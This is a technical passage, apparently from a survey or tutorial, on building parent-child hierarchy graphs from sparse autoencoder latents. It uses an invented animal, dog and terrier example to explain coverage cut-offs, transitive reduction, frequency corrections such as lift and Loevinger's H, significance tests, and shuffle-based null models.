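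Sanderson and Croft deliberately allowed a term to have several parents, so dog keeps both animal and pet. Zhang and colleagues instead assign each latent one "upper neuron", the least frequent latent that covers it. For example, their latents for Reuters and CNN both have a latent for news media as their upper neuron. A single parent keeps the graph simple, but dog's upper neuron would be pet, and its link to animal would disappear. A reader couldn't recover that link by going up from pet, because the animal latent covers only 65% of pet's firings, below Zhang and colleagues' 70% cut-off.

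Transitive reduction is a less drastic way to simplify. It deletes an edge whenever a longer path already connects the same two latents in the same direction. For the chain of animal, dog and terrier:

| | Edges |
|---|---|
| Before | animal → dog, dog → terrier, animal → terrier |
| After | animal → dog, dog → terrier |

The direct edge from animal to terrier is redundant because a path through dog already connects them. The edge from pet to terrier is redundant for the same reason. Removing both edges leaves animal → dog, pet → dog and dog → terrier.

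Reduction has to come after cycle removal. If both dog latents were still in the graph, with edges pointing at each other, a path through dog 2 would make animal → dog look redundant, and a path through dog would make animal → dog 2 look redundant. Deleting every such edge at once would leave only the two edges between the dog latents, so animal, pet and terrier would have no edges.

Even without cycles, deleting an edge assumes that the relation carries down the chain, and coverage doesn't guarantee this. The animal latent misses 50 of the dog latent's 1,000 firings, and the dog latent fires on 94 of the terrier latent's 100. If all 50 misses fell among those 94 tokens, animal could cover as little as 44% of terrier's firings. The final graph would still show animal → dog → terrier, and a reader couldn't tell whether a missing direct edge was redundant or never passed the cut-off, so it's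 worth keeping the original matrix. Meaning doesn't always carry down a chain either. Sanderson and Croft borrow an example from Woods (1997) in which a ship's captain is a profession and Captain Ahab is a ship's captain, but it is less clear how Captain Ahab relates to "profession".

Lowering the cut-off can also cause reduction to delete a strong edge. At 0.6, the edge animal → pet appears, with a coverage of 0.65. This creates a path from animal to dog through pet, so reduction deletes the direct edge animal → dog, which had a coverage of 0.95. Graphs built at two cut-offs should therefore be compared before reduction, when lowering the cut-off can only add edges.

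A parent and its children are one kind of feature family, a term Zhang and colleagues use more loosely for latents that tend to fire together. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) looked for hierarchy in such groups in early work on SAEs for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. Their method, as Grandien and colleagues describe it, was to compare how often parents fire with their children and how often the children fire with one another. In a good family, the parent often fires with its children but the children seldom fire together, as when a dog latent fires with both the terrier and poodle latents, which rarely fire at the same time. A group of latents that all fire together would show no hierarchy.

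### From raw edges to a finished graph

Grandien and colleagues give the fullest published procedure. They start from the method of Wittenmayer and colleagues, who draw an edge wherever weighted coverage reaches a cut-off. Wittenmayer and colleagues applied it to a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that its first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and this pushes general concepts towards the front of the dictionary. Grandien and colleagues also apply it to a flat TopK dictionary with 6,144 latents, in these steps:

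1. Discard every latent below the minimum of 20 firings.
2. Compute weighted coverage for the remaining pairs and draw an edge wherever it is at least 0.9.
3. Find the roots, which are latents without a parent. Keep each root that has at least five descendants, along with those descendants, and delete everything else.
4. Delete every latent whose children number at least 5% of the dictionary, which here means 308 or more.
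5. Apply transitive reduction.

The third step deletes small, isolated families because they are usually noise, but it can delete real ones too. In the invented graph, animal and pet each have only two descendants, so the step would delete all four latents, however good the edges were. It would delete more real families with a more specialised corpus or a smaller dictionary.

The fourth step targets hub latents, which fire on so many inputs that they cover almost anything. Grandien and colleagues describe them as often noisy and without real meaning. The method counts a latent's children before transitive reduction, so the total includes grandchildren that passed the cut-off directly. This makes a truly general latent at the top of a deep hierarchy more likely to exceed the limit on children. The limit is a share of the dictionary, so it also grows with dictionary size. In a dictionary of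 16 million latents, it would allow hubs with almost 800,000 children.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a hub covers a poodle latent, which covers a toy-poodle latent. All three survive the third step because the hub has many descendants. The fourth step then removes the hub and leaves an isolated pair, which the third step is meant to delete. Running the third step again afterwards would fix this. Transitive reduction does belong at the end, because deleting the dog latent after reduction would disconnect terrier from animal, even though animal covers 92% of terrier's firings.

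### The graph of a flat dictionary

For the flat TopK dictionary, the procedure gave graphs of quite different shapes depending on the model whose vectors the SAE reconstructs. The figures are means over three training runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation:

| | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the graph | 2,120 ± 42 | 833 ± 41 | 854 ± 144 |
| Edges | 3,011 ± 77 | 1,075 ± 95 | 1,423 ± 204 |
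| Roots | 161 ± 11 | 78 ± 6 | 16 ± 3 |
| Latents with children | 225 ± 16 | 124 ± 10 | 25 ± 3 |
| Average children per parent | 13.4 | 8.6 | 58.1 |

On CLIP, the graph contains about a third of the 6,144 latents. It is shallow, with about 1,880 latents one level below the 161 roots and only about 80 any lower. Latents below the roots average about 1.5 parents, so turning the graph into a tree would mean dropping roughly a third of the edges.

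It is hard to tell why the other two thirds of the dictionary are absent. A latent may have no general parent in the dictionary, or its parent may not fire often enough. The latent itself may also have fired fewer than 20 times or belonged to a family that was too small.

The graph's depth depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. One Matryoshka design in the comparison learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity at once. Its graph on CLIP has 3,341 latents, 1,147 of them on the third level or lower. Only this design's graph changed when Grandien and colleagues left out transitive reduction.

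They conclude from the small variation between seeds that the learned structures are not sensitive to SAE training. On CLIP, the numbers of latents and edges vary by only 2 to 3%, but two runs could each produce 3,011 edges without sharing a single parent-child relation. They could test this by matching the latents of the two SAEs, for instance by the images on which they fire, and counting how many parent-child pairs recur. On Gemma 4, even the number of latents in the graph varies by 17%.

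### What happens when the procedure changes

Grandien and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure on CLIP: the cut-off, the clean-up steps and the measure behind the edges.

Changing the cut-off mainly changed the size of the graph, the average coverage of its edges, and the correlation between parent and child strengths. The graph shrank noticeably at very high cut-offs. The comparison between SAE designs stayed largely the same, which was what they needed to know. This stability is less reassuring for someone who wants to use a single graph, because averages can stay steady while individual edges appear or disappear. Such a user could read a sample of edges with coverage between, say, 0.80 and 0.95, and see whether those near the lower end make less sense.

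Skipping the deletion of hubs mostly affected the flat TopK dictionary. Its graph grew, but its latents fired on less similar images and its parents fired less often with any of their children. Skipping the deletion of small families had much the same effect. So both steps improve the graph by Grandien and colleagues' quality scores, and they help the flat dictionary more than most. But the test only switched the steps on or off, so it doesn't justify choosing five descendants over three, or a limit of 5% over one of 1%. It also doesn't show how many edges would survive if the latents fired independently at the same frequencies. If a comparable number did, the stable ranking of SAE designs would reflect something other than hierarchy.

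The third change replaced weighted coverage with masked cosine similarity, which Bussmann and colleagues had used to draw trees for Matryoshka SAEs. The SAE design whose graph was empty under weighted coverage is based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, so similar latents rarely fire together. Under masked cosine similarity, its graph on CLIP had about 504 latents, but the average parent fired on only 12% of its child's firings. By Grandien and colleagues' specificity score, the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the edges.

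## Correcting for how often each latent fires

Two unrelated latents sometimes fire on the same token by chance, and if one of them fires on nearly every token, it will fire nearly every time the other does. If the invented SAE also had a dense latent that fired on 920,000 of the million tokens, independently of the dog latent, it would fire on about 920 of the dog latent's 1,000 tokens. Its coverage would be about 0.92, which passes a cut-off of 0.9 and isn't far below the animal latent's 0.95.

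### When frequency alone creates an edge

Two latents are independent if learning that one fires doesn't change the probability that the other does. For independent latents,

$$P(p\text{ fires} \mid c\text{ fires}) = P(p\text{ fires})$$

so the coverage to expect by chance is the parent's firing frequency, however often the child fires. This baseline is 0.92 for the dense latent and 0.02 for the animal latent. In the SAEs of Grandien and colleagues, where 64 of 6,144 latents fire on each image, it is about 0.01 for the average latent. They list chance baselines for four of their quality scores but none for coverage, and no single number would do, since every parent has its own.

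Weighting by the child's activation doesn't change the baseline, because a latent that fires at random on 92% of tokens also captures about 92% of the child's total activation. Weighting also makes the result noisier. Suppose a child fires 20 times, once with an activation of 200 and 19 times with an activation of 1. The strong firing supplies 91% of the total, so any latent that fires on that token passes a cut-off of 0.9. An unrelated latent that fires on 20% of tokens has a one in five chance of doing so. This example is extreme, but the child meets Grandien and colleagues' minimum of 20 firings.

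With plain coverage, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens passes by chance only if the child fires very rarely. If the child fires three times, the probability that all three firings land on the parent's tokens is 0.2³, or 0.008. That is small for one pair, but a dictionary contains a great many pairs. With 1,000 such children and 100 unrelated latents at 20%, there are 100,000 pairs, and about 800 of them will have a coverage of exactly 1. The number falls quickly as the support grows:

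| Child's support | Joint firings needed for 0.9 | Chance per pair | False edges among 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.008 | 800 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0003 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 in 10⁶ | 0.4 |
| 20 | 18 | 3 in 10¹¹ | 0.000003 |

A minimum support therefore solves the problem for moderately frequent parents but makes it worse for very frequent ones. The latent that fires 92% of the time passes the cut-off with 79% of unrelated children that fire 20 times and 99% of those that fire 1,000 times, because more data brings the measured coverage closer to 0.92.

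A high cut-off for coverage removes many frequency artifacts without any explicit correction, because few latents in most SAEs fire often enough to pass it by chance. Wittenmayer and colleagues set their cut-off for weighted coverage at 0.75, the lowest value that avoided spurious children when they inspected the resulting hierarchies, and found that it also worked well on other SAEs and datasets. An unrelated parent would need to fire on about 75% of patches to pass regularly, while their average latent fires on about 0.15%. The same cut-off would work much less well in an SAE with a handful of dense latents, each of which could become the parent of almost every other latent.

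### Lift and Loevinger's H

The simplest correction is to divide coverage by its baseline. The result is called lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(p \mid c)}{P(p)} = \frac{N\,n_{pc}}{n_p\,n_c}$$

Here *N* is the number of inputs and $n_p$ is the number on which the parent fires. For animal and dog, lift is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, so the animal latent fires 47.5 times as often on dog tokens as on tokens in general. For the dense latent and dog, lift is 0.92/0.92 = 1, as expected if the two fire independently.

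Lift is hard to use as the only criterion, partly because its maximum depends on the parent. Coverage can't exceed 1, so lift can't exceed one over the parent's firing frequency. That maximum is 50 for the animal latent, 125 for the pet latent, 5 for a latent that fires on 20% of tokens and 1.09 for the dense latent. If the child fires only when the parent does, lift equals this maximum, however many times the child fired. A child that fired once, together with the animal latent, gets a lift of 50, and so does a child that fired 1,000 times, always with the animal latent.

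Lift can also be very high when neither latent implies the other. Suppose a kennel latent fires on 200 tokens, including 10 of the terrier latent's 100. We would expect 0.02 shared tokens by chance, so the lift is 500, more than ten times the value for animal and dog. Yet the kennel latent fires on only 10% of the terrier latent's tokens. Lift is also symmetric in the two latents, so it can't determine the direction of the edge.

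Loevinger's H measures how far coverage has moved from chance towards perfect implication, as a share of the whole distance:

$$H = \frac{P(p \mid c) - P(p)}{1 - P(p)} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed misses}}{\text{expected misses}}$$

A miss is an input on which the child fires and the parent doesn't. The dog latent fires without the animal latent on 50 tokens, and would be expected to do so on 980 if the two fired independently. H is therefore 1 − 50/980, or 0.949. Psychologists use this coefficient to check whether people who solve a hard test question also solve an easier one, which is the same kind of one-way relation.

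H is 0 for independent latents and 1 for perfect implication, however often the latents fire. When the parent is rare, H is almost the same as coverage. A fixed cut-off on H requires higher coverage when the parent fires more often. For H to be at least 0.9, coverage must be at least 0.902 if the parent fires on 2% of tokens, 0.92 if it fires on 20%, and 0.992 if it fires on 92%.

Like lift, H does not account for how much data there is. The dense latent will cover all 20 firings of an unrelated child by chance about 19% of the time, giving the pair an H of 1. H also keeps edges from any dense latent whose coverage is truly perfect, such as the uninterpretable latent, firing 20% of the time, that Cao and colleagues found to cover most interpretable latents.

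### Why phi and Jaccard miss parents

Much of the work on which latents fire together uses measures that treat the two latents alike. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), a study of structure among SAE latents, defines five of them, including the phi coefficient and Jaccard similarity. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ones and zeros for firing and not firing:

$$\phi = \frac{P(p, c) - P(p)\,P(c)}{\sqrt{P(p)\,(1-P(p))\,P(c)\,(1-P(c))}}$$

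Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J = \frac{n_{pc}}{n_p + n_c - n_{pc}}$$

The animal and dog latents have a phi of 0.21 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.047. Both scores are close to the highest this pair could get, though they look like those of a barely related pair. The animal latent fires on 20,000 tokens and the dog latent on only 1,000, so the animal latent must fire without the dog latent on at least 19,000 tokens, which lowers both scores. Even if the animal latent fired on every one of the dog latent's tokens, phi would be about 0.22 and Jaccard 0.05.

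For rare latents, the highest possible Jaccard similarity is the child's frequency divided by the parent's, and the highest possible phi is roughly the square root of that ratio. The scores therefore fall as the parent gets more general relative to the child. A terrier latent that fires on 100 tokens and always with the animal latent would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.005. Five pairs from the invented SAE show how the measures differ:

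| Candidate parent → child | Coverage | Lift | H | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal → dog | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| dense latent, unrelated → dog | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dense latent, if it always fired with dog → dog | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| dog → dog 2 | 0.96 | 959 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| kennel → terrier | 0.10 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

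Any cut-off on phi or Jaccard that seems reasonable would keep the two near-duplicate dog latents and drop the true parent. However, dividing phi for the parent-child pair by the highest value that their two firing frequencies allow recovers H, since 0.210/0.221 = 0.949.

*The Geometry of Concepts* also defines the overlap coefficient, which divides the joint firings by the smaller of the two firing counts. This equals the larger of the two coverage values, 0.95 for animal and dog, so it detects one-way relations, but it doesn't correct for how often each latent fires. The simple matching coefficient is the share of inputs on which the latents agree, whether both fire or neither does. It is nearly useless for sparse latents, because almost every token counts as agreement. Animal and dog score 0.981, but would score 0.979 even if they fired independently.

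Another option is to remove frequent, generic latents before counting how often latents fire together. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) builds a graph of the concepts in a biology textbook. It compares how latents behave on that book with how they behave on a history and a geology textbook, keeps those that are characteristic of biology and pass a further check of example sentences, and then links them by Jaccard similarity. The filter removes latents for punctuation and formatting, which would otherwise connect to nearly everything. The remaining latents still differ in frequency, so a latent for cells in general would have a low Jaccard similarity with a latent for one kind of cell. This has little effect on a map of neighbouring topics but would be a serious problem for a hierarchy.

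### Significance against independence

None of these measures shows whether the counts are large enough to rule out an accident. The standard tool for that is Fisher's exact test. It keeps the two firing counts as they are, imagines the child's firings scattered at random over all *N* inputs, and gives the probability that exactly *k* of them land on the parent's inputs. This is the hypergeometric distribution:

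$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n_p}{k}\binom{N-n_p}{n_c-k}}{\binom{N}{n_c}}$$

The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed number of joint firings and every higher number. It is the chance of seeing at least that many if the latents fired independently.

The test is useful for children with little data. An SAE with 20,480 latents has about 210 million pairs, so a cautious researcher would divide the usual 0.05 threshold by that number and require a p-value below about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the parent fires every time the child does, a child of the animal latent must fire at least 6 times to meet this threshold. The child must fire at least 14 times if the parent's firing rate is 20%, and at least 266 times if the parent is the dense latent, whose rate is 92%. The test therefore sets a minimum number of child firings that depends on the parent, which makes more sense than using the same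 minimum for every parent.

When the child latent fires often, almost any pair passes the significance test. Suppose a weather latent also fires on 2% of tokens and shares 60 tokens with the dog latent, because people write about walking their dogs in the rain. We would expect 20 shared tokens by chance. The p-value is about 2 in 10¹³, which is still significant after the correction for 209 million pairs, yet the weather latent covers only 6% of the dog latent's firings. On a corpus of 35 million tokens, the size that Levinson used, even a coverage of 2.5%, compared with 2% by chance, would be nearly seven standard deviations above chance.

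Documents have topics, so latents that tend to occur in the same documents fire together more often than independent latents would. This clustering also makes the p-values too small. The main problem, though, is that a test of independence rejects the wrong hypothesis. Very few pairs of latents are exactly independent, so rejecting independence is little evidence of an edge, which requires that the child hardly ever fires without the parent. Testing for an edge requires a hypothesis about how often that happens, such as "the true coverage is below 0.7". Comparing the lower end of Wilson's interval with that threshold is a rough test of this kind.

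### A test aimed at implication

Biologists have a test that combines both ideas. *Boolean implication networks derived from large scale, whole genome microarray datasets* (Sahoo, Dill and colleagues, 2008) looked for if-then rules between genes, such as "if gene A is high, gene B is almost always high". It used 4,787 human microarrays, each measuring how strongly a tissue sample expresses thousands of genes.

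Their method labels each gene's measurements "high" or "low" using a threshold fitted to that gene, and ignores values close to the threshold because noise could put them on either side. Each pair of genes then has a four-cell table like the one for the dog and animal latents. The rule "A high implies B high" holds if the cell where A is high and B is low is nearly empty.

For latents, that cell contains the misses. Write *o* for the observed number of misses and *e* for the number expected under independence, which is $n_c(1-P(p))$. The cell counts as sparse if it meets both of these conditions:

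$$\frac{e - o}{\sqrt{e}} > 3 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{o}{n_c} + \frac{o}{N - n_p}\right) < 0.1$$

The left-hand condition requires far fewer misses than chance would produce. The right-hand condition limits the error rate, which is the average of the share of the child's firings that are misses and the share of inputs without the parent on which the child fires. For dog and animal, *o* is 50 and *e* is 980, so the left-hand value is 930/31.3 = 29.7. The error rate is 0.025, so the pair passes both conditions easily.

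Each condition rejects pairs that the other would accept. The unrelated dense latent has an acceptable error rate of about 0.04, but it has as many misses as chance predicts, so its first value is 0. A latent that fires on 2% of tokens and covers half of the dog latent's firings has a first value of 15, far above 3, but its error rate of 0.25 is too high. The first condition also sets a minimum number of firings for the child. Even with no misses, a latent must fire at least 10 times to count as a child of the animal latent, 12 times for a parent that fires on 20% of tokens, and 113 times for the dense latent.

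The cut-offs mean something different for SAE latents than for genes. A latent doesn't fire on almost all inputs, so the second share in the error rate is close to zero, and the error rate is about half of one minus coverage. An error rate of 0.1 therefore allows coverage as low as 0.80. A later study, *AI-guided discovery of the invariant host response to viral pandemics*, used stricter cut-offs of 5 and 0.05 on one of its datasets. For sparse latents, 0.05 corresponds to a coverage of 0.90. Sahoo and colleagues also required each gene to have enough high and enough low values, so that extremely lopsided genes couldn't produce implications just by being lopsided, but every SAE latent is extremely lopsided by the standards of gene data.

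Their results show how much a symmetric measure can miss in real data. Of about 3 billion pairs of gene probes, 208 million passed, and 99% of these relations were one-way. In a smaller set of genes for which they computed correlations, 98.8% of the one-way relations had a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65. Networks built on correlation often require 0.7 or more, so they would contain almost none of these relations. Some of the one-way relations are hierarchies of the kind SAE researchers want to find. For example, a gene specific to the cerebellum was high only where a gene specific to the central nervous system was also high, because the cerebellum is part of the central nervous system.

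### A published edge rule with a frequency correction

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use several of these corrections together. They trained SAEs on text embeddings, so each firing belongs to a whole text, and built a hierarchy from one with 131,072 latents. They draw an edge from parent to child only if the pair meets all of the following conditions:

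- The two latents fire together on at least 100 texts.
- The parent fires on more texts than the child.
- The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for coverage is at least 0.70.
- The child covers at most half of the parent's firings.
- Lift is at least 5.

If we treat each token in the invented SAE example as a text, the rule gives edges from animal and from pet to each of the two dog latents. It gives no edge between dog and dog 2, because each fires on well over half of the tokens where the other fires. The terrier latent gets no parent, because it fires only 100 times and the best candidate fires on 94 of those tokens.

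Coverage must be between 0.7 and 1, so requiring a lift of 5 caps the parent's frequency at between 14% and 20%, depending on the coverage. This excludes very broad latents even if they are truly related to the child. For example, a latent for English text that fired on 60% of the corpus could never be a parent, which most users would probably welcome. The lift condition does little to remove accidental matches, since even a parent that fires on 20% of texts has practically no chance of covering 70% of a child's firings by chance when the two must share at least 100 texts.

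The limit on reverse coverage also excludes some real parents. If 600 of every 1,000 texts on animals were about dogs, the animal latent couldn't become the parent of the dog latent, no matter how reliably the dog latent's firing implied the animal latent's. Peng and colleagues accept this so that the direction of each link is clear. Their condition on firing counts also rules out cycles.

Peng and colleagues' rule found 154,316 pairs, of which 114,762 remained after they removed redundant edges. The examples they print look sensible. In one, a latent for food sits above one for cheese, which sits above one for cheddar. But they chose the branches for being interpretable, and a language model wrote the labels, so the examples don't show what share of the edges is correct. They use the Wilson bound only to screen pairs, because their texts aren't all independent and they test many pairs.

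### How far real latents are from independent

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how much more often SAE latents fire together than chance predicts. They used SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 small, and several from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. For each pair of latents, they compared how often both fired on the same token with the product of their individual firing frequencies. On GPT-2 small, they counted a latent as firing only if its activation exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise.

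The observed rates were more spread out than independence predicts. Many pairs fired together less often than they would by chance, and a smaller number fired together more often. Both patterns are expected if most concepts in the dictionary belong to different topics and a few are closely related. Pairs that fired together more often than chance became less common as the SAEs got wider, and Clarke and colleagues infer that finer-grained latents fire more independently.

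However, some of the change with width comes from frequency. The number of latents that fired per token levelled off at about 30 in the larger SAEs for GPT-2 small, so doubling the width roughly halves the average latent's frequency. In a sample of about 2 million tokens, the size used for some of these counts, two average latents would fire together by chance about 3 times in the SAE with 24,576 latents and less than once in the SAE with 49,152. At such low counts, a moderate excess is hard to tell from chance and a deficit is impossible to see. Comparing widths fairly would require a larger sample for the wider SAEs.

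Clarke and colleagues then built a graph of strongly linked latents using Jaccard similarity, partly because it gives less weight to pairs in which one latent's firings contain the other's. That suits a search for latents that work together as a group, but it also gives less weight to parent-child pairs, which have this containment pattern. Clarke and colleagues raised the similarity cut-off until the largest connected cluster had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up on their own, and the remaining clusters were smaller in wider SAEs. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average cluster also shrank as L0 fell, which fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that coverage among first-letter latents drops steeply at low L0. But because each SAE had its own cut-off, the cluster sizes don't all reflect the same strength of connection.

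For Gemma 2 2B, the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text also had to be ignored, because joint firing on the beginning-of-text marker was so common that it dominated the graph. Such tokens can distort coverage too. If a child fires rarely and mostly on that marker, every other latent that fires there will appear to be its parent.

Several clusters had a hub linked to a ring of other latents, which resembles a parent with its children, but the hub isn't always a parent. In a cluster for the days of the week, each outer latent fired on one day, while the hub fired on day names without a space before them, so it marks a formatting detail rather than a concept more general than "Monday". In a cluster on the word "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of", the hub fired throughout, so it would cover the other latents almost completely and pass any of the tests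 above. When it fired alone, though, it meant "one of", and a graph that named it after those firings would place "all of" under "one of".

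## Null models for the edges of the graph

Lift, Loevinger's H and Fisher's exact test use formulas to compare a pair of latents with two independent latents. A null model makes this comparison with simulated data. It is a rule for generating firings that keeps chosen properties of the real ones, such as how often each latent fires, but removes the relation being tested. The firing matrix has a row for each token and a column for each latent. One rearranges its entries by the rule, then builds a graph from the result with the same cut-off and clean-up steps as before. If an edge appears about as readily in the rearranged data as in the real data, it is poor evidence of hierarchy.

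A null model that keeps only the latents' firing frequencies can reproduce few kinds of false edge, so edges easily pass a test against it. Null models that keep more of the data's structure can reproduce more false edges.

### Shuffling over all tokens

The weakest useful null shuffles each column of the matrix separately. Every latent keeps its number of firings and its activation strengths, but the firings land on random tokens, which removes any link between two latents. After the shuffle, the invented dense latent still covers about 92% of the dog latent's firings, which shows that this edge is a frequency artifact. The animal latent's coverage falls from 95% to about 2%.

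For plain coverage, this shuffle is unnecessary because Fisher's exact test gives the same distribution without simulation. Shuffling is useful for measures with no such formula, such as weighted coverage, which a single very strong firing can determine. One can also run a shuffled copy of the data through all five steps of Grandien and colleagues' procedure to count the edges that remain when no latents are related.

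### Shuffling within documents or positions

Latents that share a topic fire together far more often than the shuffle over all tokens predicts. Suppose the million tokens come from 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and all 1,000 of the dog latent's firings fall on 50 pages of a dog-walking blog, 20 to a page. Another latent responds to the blog's chatty style and fires on 460 of the 500 tokens on each of those pages, including words like "the", and nowhere else. It covers about 92% of the dog latent's firings, with a lift of 40. It would meet every condition in Peng and colleagues' edge rule, even though a chatty style isn't a broader category that includes dogs.

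Shuffling each latent's firings within each document shows that the edge from the style latent to the dog latent is spurious. Each latent still fires the same number of times in each document, so the effect of topic remains, but the latents' firings no longer line up token by token. After the shuffle, the style latent still covers 92% of the dog latent's firings. If the animal latent fires on 40 tokens of each blog page, its coverage of the dog latent's firings falls from 95% to 8%.

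The same approach works for positions, and so for artifacts of the beginning-of-text marker. Suppose a rare latent fires 20 times, 18 of them on the first token of a document, and another latent fires on every first token. To test the pair, one shuffles firings between documents while keeping each at its position, so a firing on a first token moves to another document's first token. The invented pairs come out as follows:

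| Candidate parent → child | Real coverage | Shuffled over all tokens | Shuffled within documents | Shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal → dog | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dense latent → dog | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| blog style → dog | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| first token → rare latent | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

Only the animal latent beats all three shuffles. Each of the two restricted shuffles exposes an edge that the other misses, so it makes sense to run both.

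Shuffling within documents also rejects some sensible parents. A latent for legal text may fire on nearly every token of a contract, and therefore nearly every time a latent for "plaintiff" or "lessee" fires. The shuffle doesn't separate this latent from the blog-style latent, because in both cases the co-firing comes from the document rather than the particular word. If an edge fails this test, that shows only that the tokens give no evidence for it beyond the shared document.

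With images, one can shuffle patches within each picture. This is impossible when the SAE's input is a single vector for the whole image, as in Grandien and colleagues' CLIP and DINOv2 experiments. One could instead shuffle within groups of similar images, though the result would depend on how the images are grouped.

### Keeping both totals

Shuffling each column separately does not preserve the number of latents that fire on each token. A TopK SAE with *k* = 64 has exactly 64 active latents on every token, but in shuffled copies most tokens have between 48 and 80. The SAE could never produce such data, so a fair null for TopK should keep the row totals as well as the column totals.

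The correction is tiny for rare latents under exact TopK. With k = 64 and 6,144 equally frequent latents, it lowers the chance coverage from 64/6,144 (1.04%) to 63/6,143 (1.03%). It matters more for SAEs whose number of active latents varies, as with BatchTopK. Suppose half the tokens have 32 active latents and half have 96. Two unrelated latents that fire in proportion to the number of active latents will fire together on 25% more tokens than expected from their frequencies, because both fire more often on the tokens with 96.

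*Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with a stronger effect, using two tables of zeros and ones with 120 rows each. In both tables, columns X and Y have 80 ones each and share 60 rows, so X covers 75% of Y. Independence would predict about 53 shared rows. A test that uses only these two columns can't tell the tables apart. In one table, the shared rows are of all kinds, but in the other they are all rows where nearly every column has a one. Gionis and colleagues generated 1,000 random versions of each table with the same row and column totals. For the mixed table, the random versions averaged 52.4 shared rows and never exceeded 59, so the actual overlap of 60 stands out. For the other, they averaged 63.2, so X and Y share slightly fewer rows than the row and column totals alone would produce.

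The random versions come from swaps. One picks two tokens and two latents such that one latent fires only on one of the tokens and the other latent only on the other, and exchanges the firings. Under TopK with *k* = 2, the tokens "terrier" and "the" from the earlier example allow one swap. With a row for each token and columns for the dog, animal and outdoors latents:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

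After a swap, each token still has two active latents, and each latent fires as often as before. Repeated swaps scramble the matrix without changing these counts. Because the child's number of firings stays fixed, a test of the joint count is also a test of coverage, as Gionis and colleagues point out for the equivalent measure in data mining.

Swapping is biased if only successful swaps count as steps, because the process then visits arrangements with more possible swaps more often. Gionis and colleagues correct this by counting failed attempts as steps too. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (2020) gives the corrected procedure in a few lines and extends it to preserve clusters of similar rows, which would suit an SAE with one vector per image.

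Ecologists need the same kind of null. Their matrices record which species live at which sites, and the totals matter because some species live almost anywhere and some sites support almost anything. Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm*, replaced single swaps with trades between whole lists, modelled on children exchanging baseball cards:

1. List the sites' species, or the species' sites, whichever gives fewer lists.
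2. Pick two lists at random and find the entries that appear in only one of them.
3. Exchange a random number of these, one for one.
4. Repeat with other pairs of lists.

On a half-full 100 by 100 matrix, fewer than 200 trades scrambled the entries as thoroughly as about 50,000 swaps, in about a twentieth of the time. An SAE usually has fewer latents than the corpus has tokens, so each list would contain the tokens on which one latent fires.

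The number of swaps to run is partly a matter of judgement. *Spectral Gap for the Binary Fixed-Margin Swap Chain* (2026) proves that the number needed grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, for any row and column totals. Gionis and colleagues cite a practical estimate of about as many steps as the matrix has ones. For a million tokens with 64 active latents each, that is 64 million swaps, and recounting all pairs afterwards takes about 4 billion additions. Twenty random copies would take less computation than Levinson's single count over 35 million tokens.

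*Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) avoids the simulation by preserving the row and column totals only on average. This gives each cell its own probability of holding a one, and these probabilities determine the expected joint count of any pair. Under exact TopK, every token has the same total, so the cell probabilities reduce to the latents' firing frequencies and the result is the independence baseline again. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) is stricter and allows exchanges only between two rows, or two columns, with equal totals. Under exact TopK, any two tokens meet this condition, so the restriction has no effect. Both methods are therefore mainly useful for SAEs whose number of active latents varies from token to token.

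### Replacing one latent with another of the same frequency

The last null keeps the firings as they are and changes which latents are paired. To test whether the animal latent is the parent of the dog latent, one takes 200 other latents that fire on roughly 2% of tokens and computes the fraction of the dog latent's firing that each one covers. Because these are real latents, their firings already come in bursts and follow topics, which a shuffle would have to imitate. If none of them reaches a coverage of 0.95, the empirical p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

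This null exposes edges that depend more on the child than on the parent. If a rare latent fires mostly on the beginning-of-text marker, many frequent latents will also fire there, so the proposed parent won't stand out among them.

Replacing the child instead reveals hubs. The uninterpretable hub that Cao and colleagues found covers the dog latent far more than shuffles over all tokens would predict, and it may also cover it far more than other latents that fire equally often do. But if one replaces the dog latent with 200 unrelated latents of the same frequency, the hub covers most of those too, whereas the animal latent should cover hardly any.

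A matched latent may belong to the same hierarchy. For example, a latent for mammals would cover the dog latent nearly as well as the animal latent does, which would raise the p-value even though it supports the hierarchy. Reading the names of the best substitutes reveals such cases. Also, a latent that fires on 92% of tokens may have no match.

### From a null to a cut-off

Testing each pair with a p-value is impractical for a whole dictionary. With 500 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501. Passing the multiple-comparisons correction for 210 million pairs would require over four billion copies.

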